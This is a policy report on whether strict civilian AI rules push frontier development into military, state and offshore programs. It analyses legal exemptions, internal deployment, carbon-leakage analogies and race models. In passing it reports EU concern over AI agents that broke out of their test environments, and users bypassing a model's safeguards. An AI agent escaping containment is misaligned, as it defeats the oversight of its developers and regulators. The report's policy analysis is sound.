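# Strict civilian AI rules and the displacement of frontier development into military, state and offshore programs

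## What the displacement claim says

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), displacement occurs when developers respond to a rule by moving work somewhere the rule does not reach, instead of complying or stopping. For example, a company plans to train a model larger than any before it, which takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialized chips. A civilian regulator, worried about what the model could do, refuses permission. The company then signs a contract with the defense ministry, whose projects fall outside the law, and trains the model on a military network. Or it sets up a subsidiary in a country with no such law and rents a data center there. In both cases the company still produces the model, but the regulator has no record of the training run and fewer outsiders can examine the result.

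According to the displacement claim, strict civilian rules would usually push the riskiest frontier development into state programs, secret contract work and permissive countries rather than end it. Strict civilian rules here are legal duties that a non-military authority enforces on commercial developers, and frontier development is the building of models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The argument is at least as old as the first calls for a pause in AI training. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* gave three ways a pause could raise the risk of catastrophe, one of which was that research would move underground and to countries with looser safety requirements.

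A recent case roughly fits the displacement claim, though the rule involved was an export control and not a safety law. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Chinese developers rented computing power on those chips in data centers outside China, and the US Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against the practice until 16 November 2026. The developers kept working by running their computation where the restriction did not apply.

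### What counts as displacement

Much of what companies say about the burden of regulation concerns expense and delay, which do not by themselves displace development. A developer that hires auditors, files incident reports and releases its model two months late has complied. Its complaints may be fair and the rule may be a poor one, but the regulator can still see the work.

Withdrawing a service can be mistaken for displacing development. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to pull out of states where compliance becomes too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Users in those states would lose a product, but it does not follow that anyone would train a model somewhere with less oversight.

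Displacement is hardest to distinguish from growth in government programs that would have happened without any rule. The US government already runs SIPRNet and JWICS, classified networks with no connection to the commercial internet. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the security needs behind these networks will also produce a classified track of AI development, without anyone setting out to design one. The paper argues by analogy and does not estimate the track's size. But if it is even roughly right, finding a large classified program some years after a strict civilian law passed would be only weak evidence that the law caused it.

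Suppose a defense ministry would have paid for three large training runs next year with or without a strict civilian AI law, but pays for four after the law passes. Displacement accounts for at most one run, and only if that run continues work the law blocked. If the ministry funded the extra run because a border crisis raised its budget that year, the run doesn't count. Nobody can observe the year without the law, so the figure of three is always an estimate. This counterfactual problem applies to all evidence of displacement, from defense contracts to new data centers abroad. The United States offers a partial baseline. Its civilian rules have been light so far, so the military AI work that grew there in 2025 and 2026 must have grown mainly for reasons other than strict civilian rules.

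### The five premises

Displacement makes a strict rule harmful on balance only if all of the following hold.

1. The rule binds commercial developers but not every possible host of the work.
2. The rule costs a developer so much that moving is better than either complying or stopping.
3. Some destination has the chips, money, staff and legal permission to carry on the work.
4. Oversight at that destination is weaker than at home.
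5. The added risk at the destination exceeds the risk that the rule removes at home.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to a prediction that work will move. Whether the move does harm depends on premises 4 and 5. In public debate, people often go straight from the existence of an exemption to the conclusion that regulation backfires.

Gaps in coverage are the easiest part of the claim to document. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a survey of AI regulation for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the most wide-ranging and robust civil frameworks exempt military and related uses. Cheverton also warned her defense readers not to rely on those exemptions. AI is dual-use, so a rule on general-purpose models can change what an armed force can buy even when the law exempts the force itself. An exempt program that builds on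 commercial models is therefore less insulated from civil rules than the legal text suggests. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper, in which Cheverton urges the defense community to take part in civil rulemaking.

The displacement claim is most plausible for bans and caps and least plausible for disclosure duties, because whether a developer is better off moving or complying depends heavily on what the rule demands. New York's new frontier law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its fullest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For those companies, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue and a later one at most 0.6%. A developer seems unlikely to move a training run to another country to avoid penalties of that size. A law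 that forbade the run would give the developer a stronger reason to move, because complying would mean giving up the model.

Developers can also stay and fight a rule. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement built around notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The law changed without anyone having to leave. A forecast that includes only complying, stopping and moving as possible responses will overstate how much work moves.

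The rented chips show that developers can get computing power across a border, but they show less about whether developers could get everything else they need there. The Chinese developers already had staff, money and their own government's permission, all of which an American company starting afresh abroad would have to secure.

Oversight of a secret program should be compared with civilian oversight as it actually works. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that Brussels had learned from the press of some incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what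 their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Work that moves beyond such a regulator's reach therefore escapes only partial oversight. Still, the press could report those incidents, and the Commission could ask about them specifically. Neither would be likely in a classified program, where the details are secret by law.

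Premise 5 compares risks, which requires estimates of their size, and the claim's supporters seldom offer any. If a rule ends nine dangerous projects and drives a tenth into a secret laboratory, it still reduces the total danger unless the tenth becomes many times as dangerous as it was before.

### Three uses of one claim

Opponents of regulation, supporters of nationalization and supporters of wider regulation all appeal to the claim that strict civilian rules push frontier AI development into military, state and offshore programs. They disagree about the remedy, so proof that development moves would not settle their dispute.

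The most familiar version of the claim comes from opponents of strict rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), OpenAI warned in its March 2025 submission to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a location, legal form or customer to fall under weaker rules. OpenAI's interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the argument, but does not refute it. Abiri, a law professor who rejects the argument, points out that the case for deregulating to win a race with China also depends on the assumptions that a lead won through speed will last, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

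Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to argue against the idea of a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These figures are now old. A narrow gap weakens the case for giving up safeguards to stay ahead, but it also makes a capable foreign host more plausible. Abiri's reply on cost, that well-designed rules often help innovation, is less well supported because, as he acknowledges, much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation.

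OpenAI's warning also conflates the worry that the United States will fall behind with the worry that development will move elsewhere. If American developers slow down and a Chinese laboratory that was already building its own models pulls ahead, the United States has lost ground, but no work has moved, because the laboratory would have pursued its projects anyway.

Some opponents of strict rules object on safety grounds. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the most likely ways of implementing it would set safety back. *Radical Optionality* repeats the warning that overly restrictive regulation may drive development to places with less oversight, and recommends that governments build the capacity to regulate later instead of committing themselves now.

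Supporters of nationalization, in which a government takes ownership of a company or its assets, can accept the whole prediction and welcome the outcome. They can argue that if strict rules will send frontier work to the state anyway, the state should take it on deliberately and design the oversight in advance. Proposals for milder forms of centralization draw on the same reasoning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that might eventually conduct most or even all of the largest training runs, while private developers outside it built smaller models or adapted the partnership's. The paper lists as drawbacks a fall in the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, more bureaucracy, and less variety in how developers train models.

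Advocates of wider regulation conclude that a rule that displaces development is too narrow. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, the campaign group ControlAI opposes a ban on data centers in the United States alone, arguing that it would weaken the country scientifically, economically and militarily. The group wants to prohibit artificial superintelligence itself instead. Its objection to the data center ban is closer to the race argument than to displacement proper, but believers in displacement can share its conclusion that a rule's scope matters as much as its severity.

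### Civilian rules in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026 delayed the separate duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, though a developer that loses the European market can still train models.

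Enforcement so far has consisted of asking AI providers for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the escaped agents. Virkkunen said investigations could follow.

In the United States the binding rules come from the states, and in early December only California's frontier law, SB 53, is in force. Since January 2026 it has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the National Law Review's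 *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if any part of their development, deployment or operation takes place in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered. Large developers must also submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House announced dates for it. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The Director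 of National Intelligence chairs the federal Super Intelligence Force (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*), which is a coordinating body and not a regulator of this kind.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

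None of the American measures now in force or about to start requires a developer to get permission before a training run. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and specified that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a Hoover Institution paper. No American developer has therefore faced the refusal in the opening example, and the full scenario is untested in the United States. The evidence has to come from other technologies, export controls, four months of European enforcement and the predictions of companies with a stake in the answer. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If enacted, a statute of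 that kind would give developers their first strong reason to consider a defense contract or a foreign data center as an alternative to compliance.

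## When displacement makes a rule backfire

The last of the five premises is that displacement adds more risk than a rule removes. Whether this is true depends on how much of the risk moves, how much more dangerous the work becomes where it goes, and how well the rule controls the risk that stays. The formula below is this report's own illustration of that balance, not a published result, and its inputs are hypothetical.

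Real-world figures are scarce, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review article, found few attempts to quantify what AI regulation would do.

### The break-even condition

Set the total risk from frontier development before the rule at 1. The displaced share, d, is the fraction of the risk-bearing work that moves out of the rule's reach because of the rule. The other 1 − d stays, and the rule cuts its risk by a fraction s, which leaves (1 − d)(1 − s). The work that moves has a risk ratio, k, which is its risk at the destination divided by its risk at home before the rule. It contributes dk. The total after the rule is therefore

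(1 − d)(1 − s) + dk

The rule lowers risk if this total is below 1. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in d gives d(k − 1 + s) < s, so the condition is

d < s / (k − 1 + s)

The division is valid only if k is greater than 1 − s. If k is lower, displaced work is safer than it would have been at home under the rule, and no amount of displacement can make the rule backfire.

Suppose the rule makes the work that stays 40% safer, so that s = 0.4. If the destination is as dangerous as home was before the rule (k = 1), the threshold is 100%, so even if all the work left, total risk would only return to its original level. If the destination is twice as dangerous (k = 2), the rule backfires once more than about 29% of the risk-bearing work moves. At k = 5, the threshold is about 9%. The table also covers a weak rule and a ban that everyone who stays obeys.

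| Cut in risk for work that stays (s) | Threshold at k = 1 | Threshold at k = 2 | Threshold at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak rule) | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 29% | 9% |
| 1 (fully effective ban) | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Even a little displacement can make a weak rule backfire, because the rule removes little risk at home to offset the added risk elsewhere. It takes much more displacement to make a ban backfire, but a ban will probably also cause more. A legislator therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a stricter rule is safer, because that depends on how fast d rises with strictness.

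Some developers will give up a project when they can neither comply nor move. If a share c of the work stops altogether, the total becomes (1 − c − d)(1 − s) + dk, and the threshold rises to

(s + c(1 − s)) / (k − 1 + s)

With c = 0.2, s = 0.4 and k = 2, the rule backfires only if the displaced share exceeds about 37%, instead of 29%. A rule that ends nine of ten equally risky projects and displaces the tenth breaks even at k = 10.

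The displaced share, d, has to be a share of risk, and counting projects instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of projects carry 40% of the risk and only those projects move, with s = 0.4 and k = 2 as before. An analyst who counts projects would set d at 0.1 and get a total of 0.74, a 26% fall in risk. The correct d is 0.4, which gives a total of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.16, so the rule raises risk by 16% even though 90% of projects stay and comply.

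This error could easily happen with AI. A rule that targets the largest training runs gives the most dangerous projects the strongest reason to leave. But those projects also need the most chips and power, which may make them the hardest to move.

### Carbon leakage

Climate economists developed this reasoning to study what happens when one country limits emissions and others do not. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defined the rate of carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. A rate of 100% means the policy has not reduced global emissions, which corresponds to the break-even point above. In the example where the riskiest projects moved, risk elsewhere rose by 0.8 while risk at home fell by 0.64, a leakage rate of 125%.

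Factories that relocate are only one cause of leakage. A carbon limit also reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. The AI equivalent might be a cap on training in one country that leaves more chips for buyers elsewhere. Leakage can also be negative if companies develop cleaner technology under the limit and it spreads abroad. Safety techniques could spread the same way.

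Economists have to rely on models to estimate leakage before a policy takes effect, and the models disagree widely. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed research on schemes in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the estimated leakage rate ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Covering an extra ten percentage points of world emissions was associated with a leakage rate nearly five points lower. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort. For AI, this suggests that covering the most likely hosts of displaced development matters more than the number of countries that sign up.

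Studies of schemes already in operation have mostly found less leakage than the models predicted. Chen and colleagues pooled the three usable studies of trade in goods and found no statistically significant effect. However, four studies of investment found that companies directed new investment away from places with a scheme. If AI developers behaved similarly, displacement would first affect where they build new data centers, and a regulator that watched only existing sites would miss it.

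Estimates for particular industries are also well below 100% on average. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3%, but the mean was 14% because a minority of cases, especially in basic metals and small open economies, had much higher rates. For cement and steel, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* estimated that leakage offset around 13% of domestic reductions.

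These low figures partly reflect mild policy. Most of the trade studies in the review by Chen and colleagues cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, and Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, point out that carbon prices were historically low. Light AI rules that displace nothing would be equally poor evidence about strict ones. Leakage may also be much larger in electricity. One study in the review put leakage from American power plants at 42% and suggested that the total might exceed 100% after counting extra US coal exports.

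Carbon is also easier to measure. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and engineers can estimate how much more a foreign steel plant emits than a domestic one. No comparable measure of k exists for an AI project that moves into a classified program. The evidence on those programs covers the quality of oversight but not the size of the risk.

### What models of AI races add

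The break-even formula treats each project's risk as independent of what its rivals do. Game theorists have studied how rivals affect one another, but usually with models that don't let developers move elsewhere.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions improves a team's chances. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams also have a degree of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

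If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams and enmity e is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these probabilities to zero and 60%. Displacement could therefore make a race more dangerous if it added a team or made the teams more hostile, as moving development from companies to rival militaries might. A government program that absorbed several companies' projects would tend to make the race less dangerous by reducing the number of teams.

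Another result from the model complicates the displacement claim. When two fully hostile teams with µ = 1 can see each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Classified work would then have the benefit of hiding capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make agreements between teams harder to reach.

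Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Both lose everything if disaster strikes, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even without a regulator. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms that would stop if their rivals stopped can end up in a war of attrition when they cannot monitor one another well. Classified programs run for years while their governments watch each other, so these models seem to fit them better than one in which each team chooses its precautions once.

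Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when regulation would improve a race. Developers in their model either follow safety procedures, which take time and money, or ignore them and work faster. Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close. If everyone is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only if it avoids a disaster. Developers are therefore better off on average if all are careless than if all are careful when the probability of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. Each developer is tempted to be careless at even higher risks, because it can take the whole prize from a careful rival, so carelessness spreads whenever the probability of disaster is below about 78%.

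Regulation helps between 33% and 78%, where developers would be better off if all were careful but competition makes them careless. Above 78% they are careful anyway, so a rule has no effect, and below 33% a rule lowers the average payoff. The middle range widens as more teams compete. If the prize is far off, Han and colleagues instead recommend encouraging risk-taking in the middle range.

The lower boundary should not guide policy on catastrophic risk. The model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff and leaves out losses to anyone else, so a 30% chance of disaster can look acceptable. Counting harm to the public would widen the range in which regulation helps.

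A rule can backfire even when it displaces no development. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists that adapt its system for particular uses. A weak safety minimum for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe, because the developer cuts its own safety spending and relies on the specialists to meet the minimum. Setting minimum standards for both removes the problem. A civilian rule that covered only commercial applications could therefore do harm before any displacement began.

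None of these models includes the cost of leaving. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models how users, developers and regulators interact, acknowledges in its limitations that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules and that competition between regulatory blocs needs explicit modelling. The race models can therefore help estimate k and describe how rivals behave, but they do not estimate d.

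### Where the formula fails

Adding up risks works only when each risk is small. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a rule ends nine of them and drives the tenth somewhere that doubles its risk. The overall probability falls from 9.6% to 2%, close to the four-fifths reduction the formula gives. If each project instead has a 50% chance, the same rule raises the overall probability from 99.9% to 100%, yet the formula still gives a four-fifths reduction. When one system is enough to cause a catastrophe and several developers are likely to build it, stopping most of them achieves little unless the rule also reaches the rest.

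The formula also leaves out rivals that were never subject to the rule. With s = 0.4, k = 2 and d = 0.2, the total is 0.88, an apparent gain of 0.12. If foreign programs carried as much risk as the home industry did at the start, a 12% increase in their risk would cancel that gain. A large new military program could provoke such an increase. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments.

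Rivals may also slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that put half their computing power into making their systems more capable, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. If one company cuts that research almost to nothing, the others reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three would lower it to 6%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not data, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. However, when the prize for winning in the model is small relative to the rest of what the companies stand to lose, a slight slowdown by one makes the others speed up.

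Finally, s and k change over time. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been. A project that lost a year moving to a military network could therefore become safer, if researchers elsewhere kept learning and the project could use their results. Computing power would also have grown during that year, so the project could advance faster when it resumed. If safety research produced nothing useful, delay in the same model would only prolong exposure to the danger. A government weighing a strict rule would need to estimate k over the whole life of a displaced program, including the years after its overseers had gained experience.

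## Defense and national-security exemptions in AI law

AI work can fall outside a law without leaving the country if the law exempts certain customers or purposes. The clearest examples are national-security exemptions, which exclude defense, intelligence or security uses. These exemptions usually depend on a system's purpose, so a company can be covered for one product and exempt for another. They also differ in whether they cover developing a model or only using it, and frontier development can move outside the law this way only if the exemption covers development.

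### What the laws exempt

The EU AI Act has the most detailed exemption clause. Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The exemption also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, so an American company could run a system in Virginia for a European army without the Act applying. Even the Act's outright bans do not apply to exempt systems. For other systems, breaking a ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

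The Act also has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(8) matters more for frontier development because it includes commercial projects, but the exemption is not complete. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that providers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks over a model's whole life, including before release.

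| Law | Who or what is exempt | Purpose | Development or only use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems, whoever supplies or uses them | Exclusively military, defense or national security | Supply and use |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | AI systems and models | Solely scientific research and development | Both |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | Any | Development only |
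| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defense, and national-security activities if a country so chooses | Defense or national security | Both |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI within categories that a presidential decree sets | Solely defense or national security | Both |
| China's generative AI measures | Organizations that offer no generative AI service to the public | Any | Both |
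| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers whose federal contracts strictly conflict with the act | Any federal contract | Both, as far as the conflict extends |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defense. Each country may also choose not to apply it to national-security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention binds states, so it would constrain developers only through national laws.

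South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for defense or national security. On a literal reading, a commercial model that the army later bought would not qualify, because its developer built it for other customers too. Under the EU Act, an army's use of the same model would be exempt.

China's 2023 measures apply to organizations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, so no separate exemption is needed for military work that involves no such service. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A military contractor with no public product therefore falls outside the measures, as does a commercial laboratory until it launches one.

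California's clause is narrower because it removes only the duties that conflict with a contract. If a federal contract barred a developer from telling state officials about a classified incident, the developer could probably withhold that report, but it would still have to provide California with its safety framework and reports on other incidents. The clause doesn't apply in New York or Illinois, whose acts take effect in January 2027, so the contract would excuse the developer there only if those acts or federal law allowed it.

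In many other countries, developers face few binding rules from which they could be exempted. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Those 19 jurisdictions have no strict civilian rules for a developer to escape through a defense contract, though such a contract might still bring money or chips.

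### One model through the EU's exclusive-purpose test

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the EU exemption as covering systems designed exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. Under Article 2(3), however, the exemption depends on whether people supply or use a system exclusively for those purposes. That can change long after the design is finished, for example if a company trains a large general-purpose model for a defense ministry and then finds other customers.

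Article 2(8) exempts most of the company's work during training, though the duty to assess systemic risks could cover training if the model later came under the Act. Once the ministry has the system and uses it only for defense, Article 2(3) exempts it. However, Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, meaning complete products, while the research exclusions mention both systems and models. If selling the model to the ministry counts as placing it on the market, a literal reader could argue that the duties on general-purpose models apply even though the system is exempt. A government would reply that the same article protects member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity does the work.

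The legal disagreement about private contractors is more developed. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* that the national-security exception to EU law covers only purely governmental activity. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), says that the Act's exemption, which covers any type of entity, arguably contradicts that ruling, and that the court's case law overrides the Act. If she is right, the company in the example could lose its exemption, although the ministry would keep its own.

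If the company also sells the model to hospitals, the model no longer serves defense exclusively. Under recital 24, a system that a company markets for both exempt and non-exempt purposes falls within the Act, and the provider must make it comply. The company must then prepare the technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary that the Act requires for general-purpose models. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Further duties will apply if a hospital product counts as high-risk, but not before December 2027. The ministry may continue using the system for defense. If the ministry had marketed the model to hospitals itself, it could have become the provider, because the European Commission's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

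Besliu (2026) interviewed Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Gambula said that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. People disagree about how useful compliance is at that point. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Besliu that it comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. The data may also be classified, which would make it hard to write an informative public summary.

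Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both markets to need two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. But a company could also sell the compliant version to everyone, which might be cheaper than maintaining two. The exemption would then make little practical difference.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act exempts civilian AI systems when someone uses them for national security. If an intelligence service buys a system that a company also sells to hospitals, the service's use is therefore exempt. The company must still meet its duties under the Act because the system remains on sale to hospitals. EU data protection law may also apply if a private company originally collected the personal data that the service feeds into the system.

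The AI Act excludes national security but covers public security, and the two are hard to tell apart. The Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, but EU law defines public security in similar terms. As Vogiatzoglou reads the case law, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. She points out that a developer cannot apply this distinction when it puts a system on the market. If an intelligence service let the police use an exempt model for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use. eucrim reports that Commission guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exclusions, but Vogiatzoglou expects some national governments to stretch them.

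The exemption covers modified systems, so the service can fine-tune the model for targeting, by training it further on military data, without bringing its version back under the Act. This holds even if a contractor does the work. The original developer must assess the risks of the model it sells to hospitals over that model's whole life, but the Act does not spell out whether this includes a secret version that the developer may never see. If border police later used the targeting version for ordinary law enforcement, they would have to make sure it complied with the Act.

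Because of the exclusive-purpose test, a defense contract is a poor way to avoid the Act if a company also wants to sell the model. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems solely for national security to escape compliance would be profitable. The exemption is more useful for a project that a government pays for in full and keeps to itself. Even then, the developer gains little freedom during training, since Article 2(8) already exempts most of that work for civilian models. It benefits mainly after delivery, when a civilian provider's duties would begin.

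### Models that never reach the public

Developers can also stay outside some rules by using a model only internally. The EU's duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, and China's measures apply when a service opens to the public. By then, a developer's staff may have used the model for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers increasingly use internal models to build their successors, so some of the most consequential work happens before release.

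It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use, but for models it refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo's preferred answer relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools, computing power and permission to act, and adding these turns it into an AI system. On this reading, most internal models would fall under the Act.

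However, the same recital waives the model duties for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research tools fit that description. It could also invoke Article 2(6) for a system built solely for scientific research, and Pistillo accepts that the article would exclude some internal systems. Keeping the system in the United States would not necessarily avoid the Act, which also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That output could include research results that a developer shares with its own staff in a European office.

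California's SB 53 is more explicit, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. New York's act will require regular summaries of such risks once it takes effect.

In its 2026 paper *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policies, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" in federal policy. A June 2026 executive order lets federal agencies test a model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to share it with other trusted partners. If the developer plans to keep the model to itself, the testing period may never begin. The order also provides for discussions about models still in development, but the institute considers it unclear whether these would give the government access to the models.

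The institute finds a similar gap in export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic not to let foreign nationals, including those it employed, use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, after learning that users could bypass the models' safeguards. In response, Anthropic cut off everyone's access, and the department eased the controls later that month. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the order named only those two models. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls. The government also cannot see the work of developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

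To close the gap, the institute would base disclosure on capability instead of release. A developer would disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matched or exceeded the developer's previous best results on a classified government benchmark. The government could do this by extending the voluntary scheme, requiring access, or asking for periodic reports on capabilities and security weaknesses.

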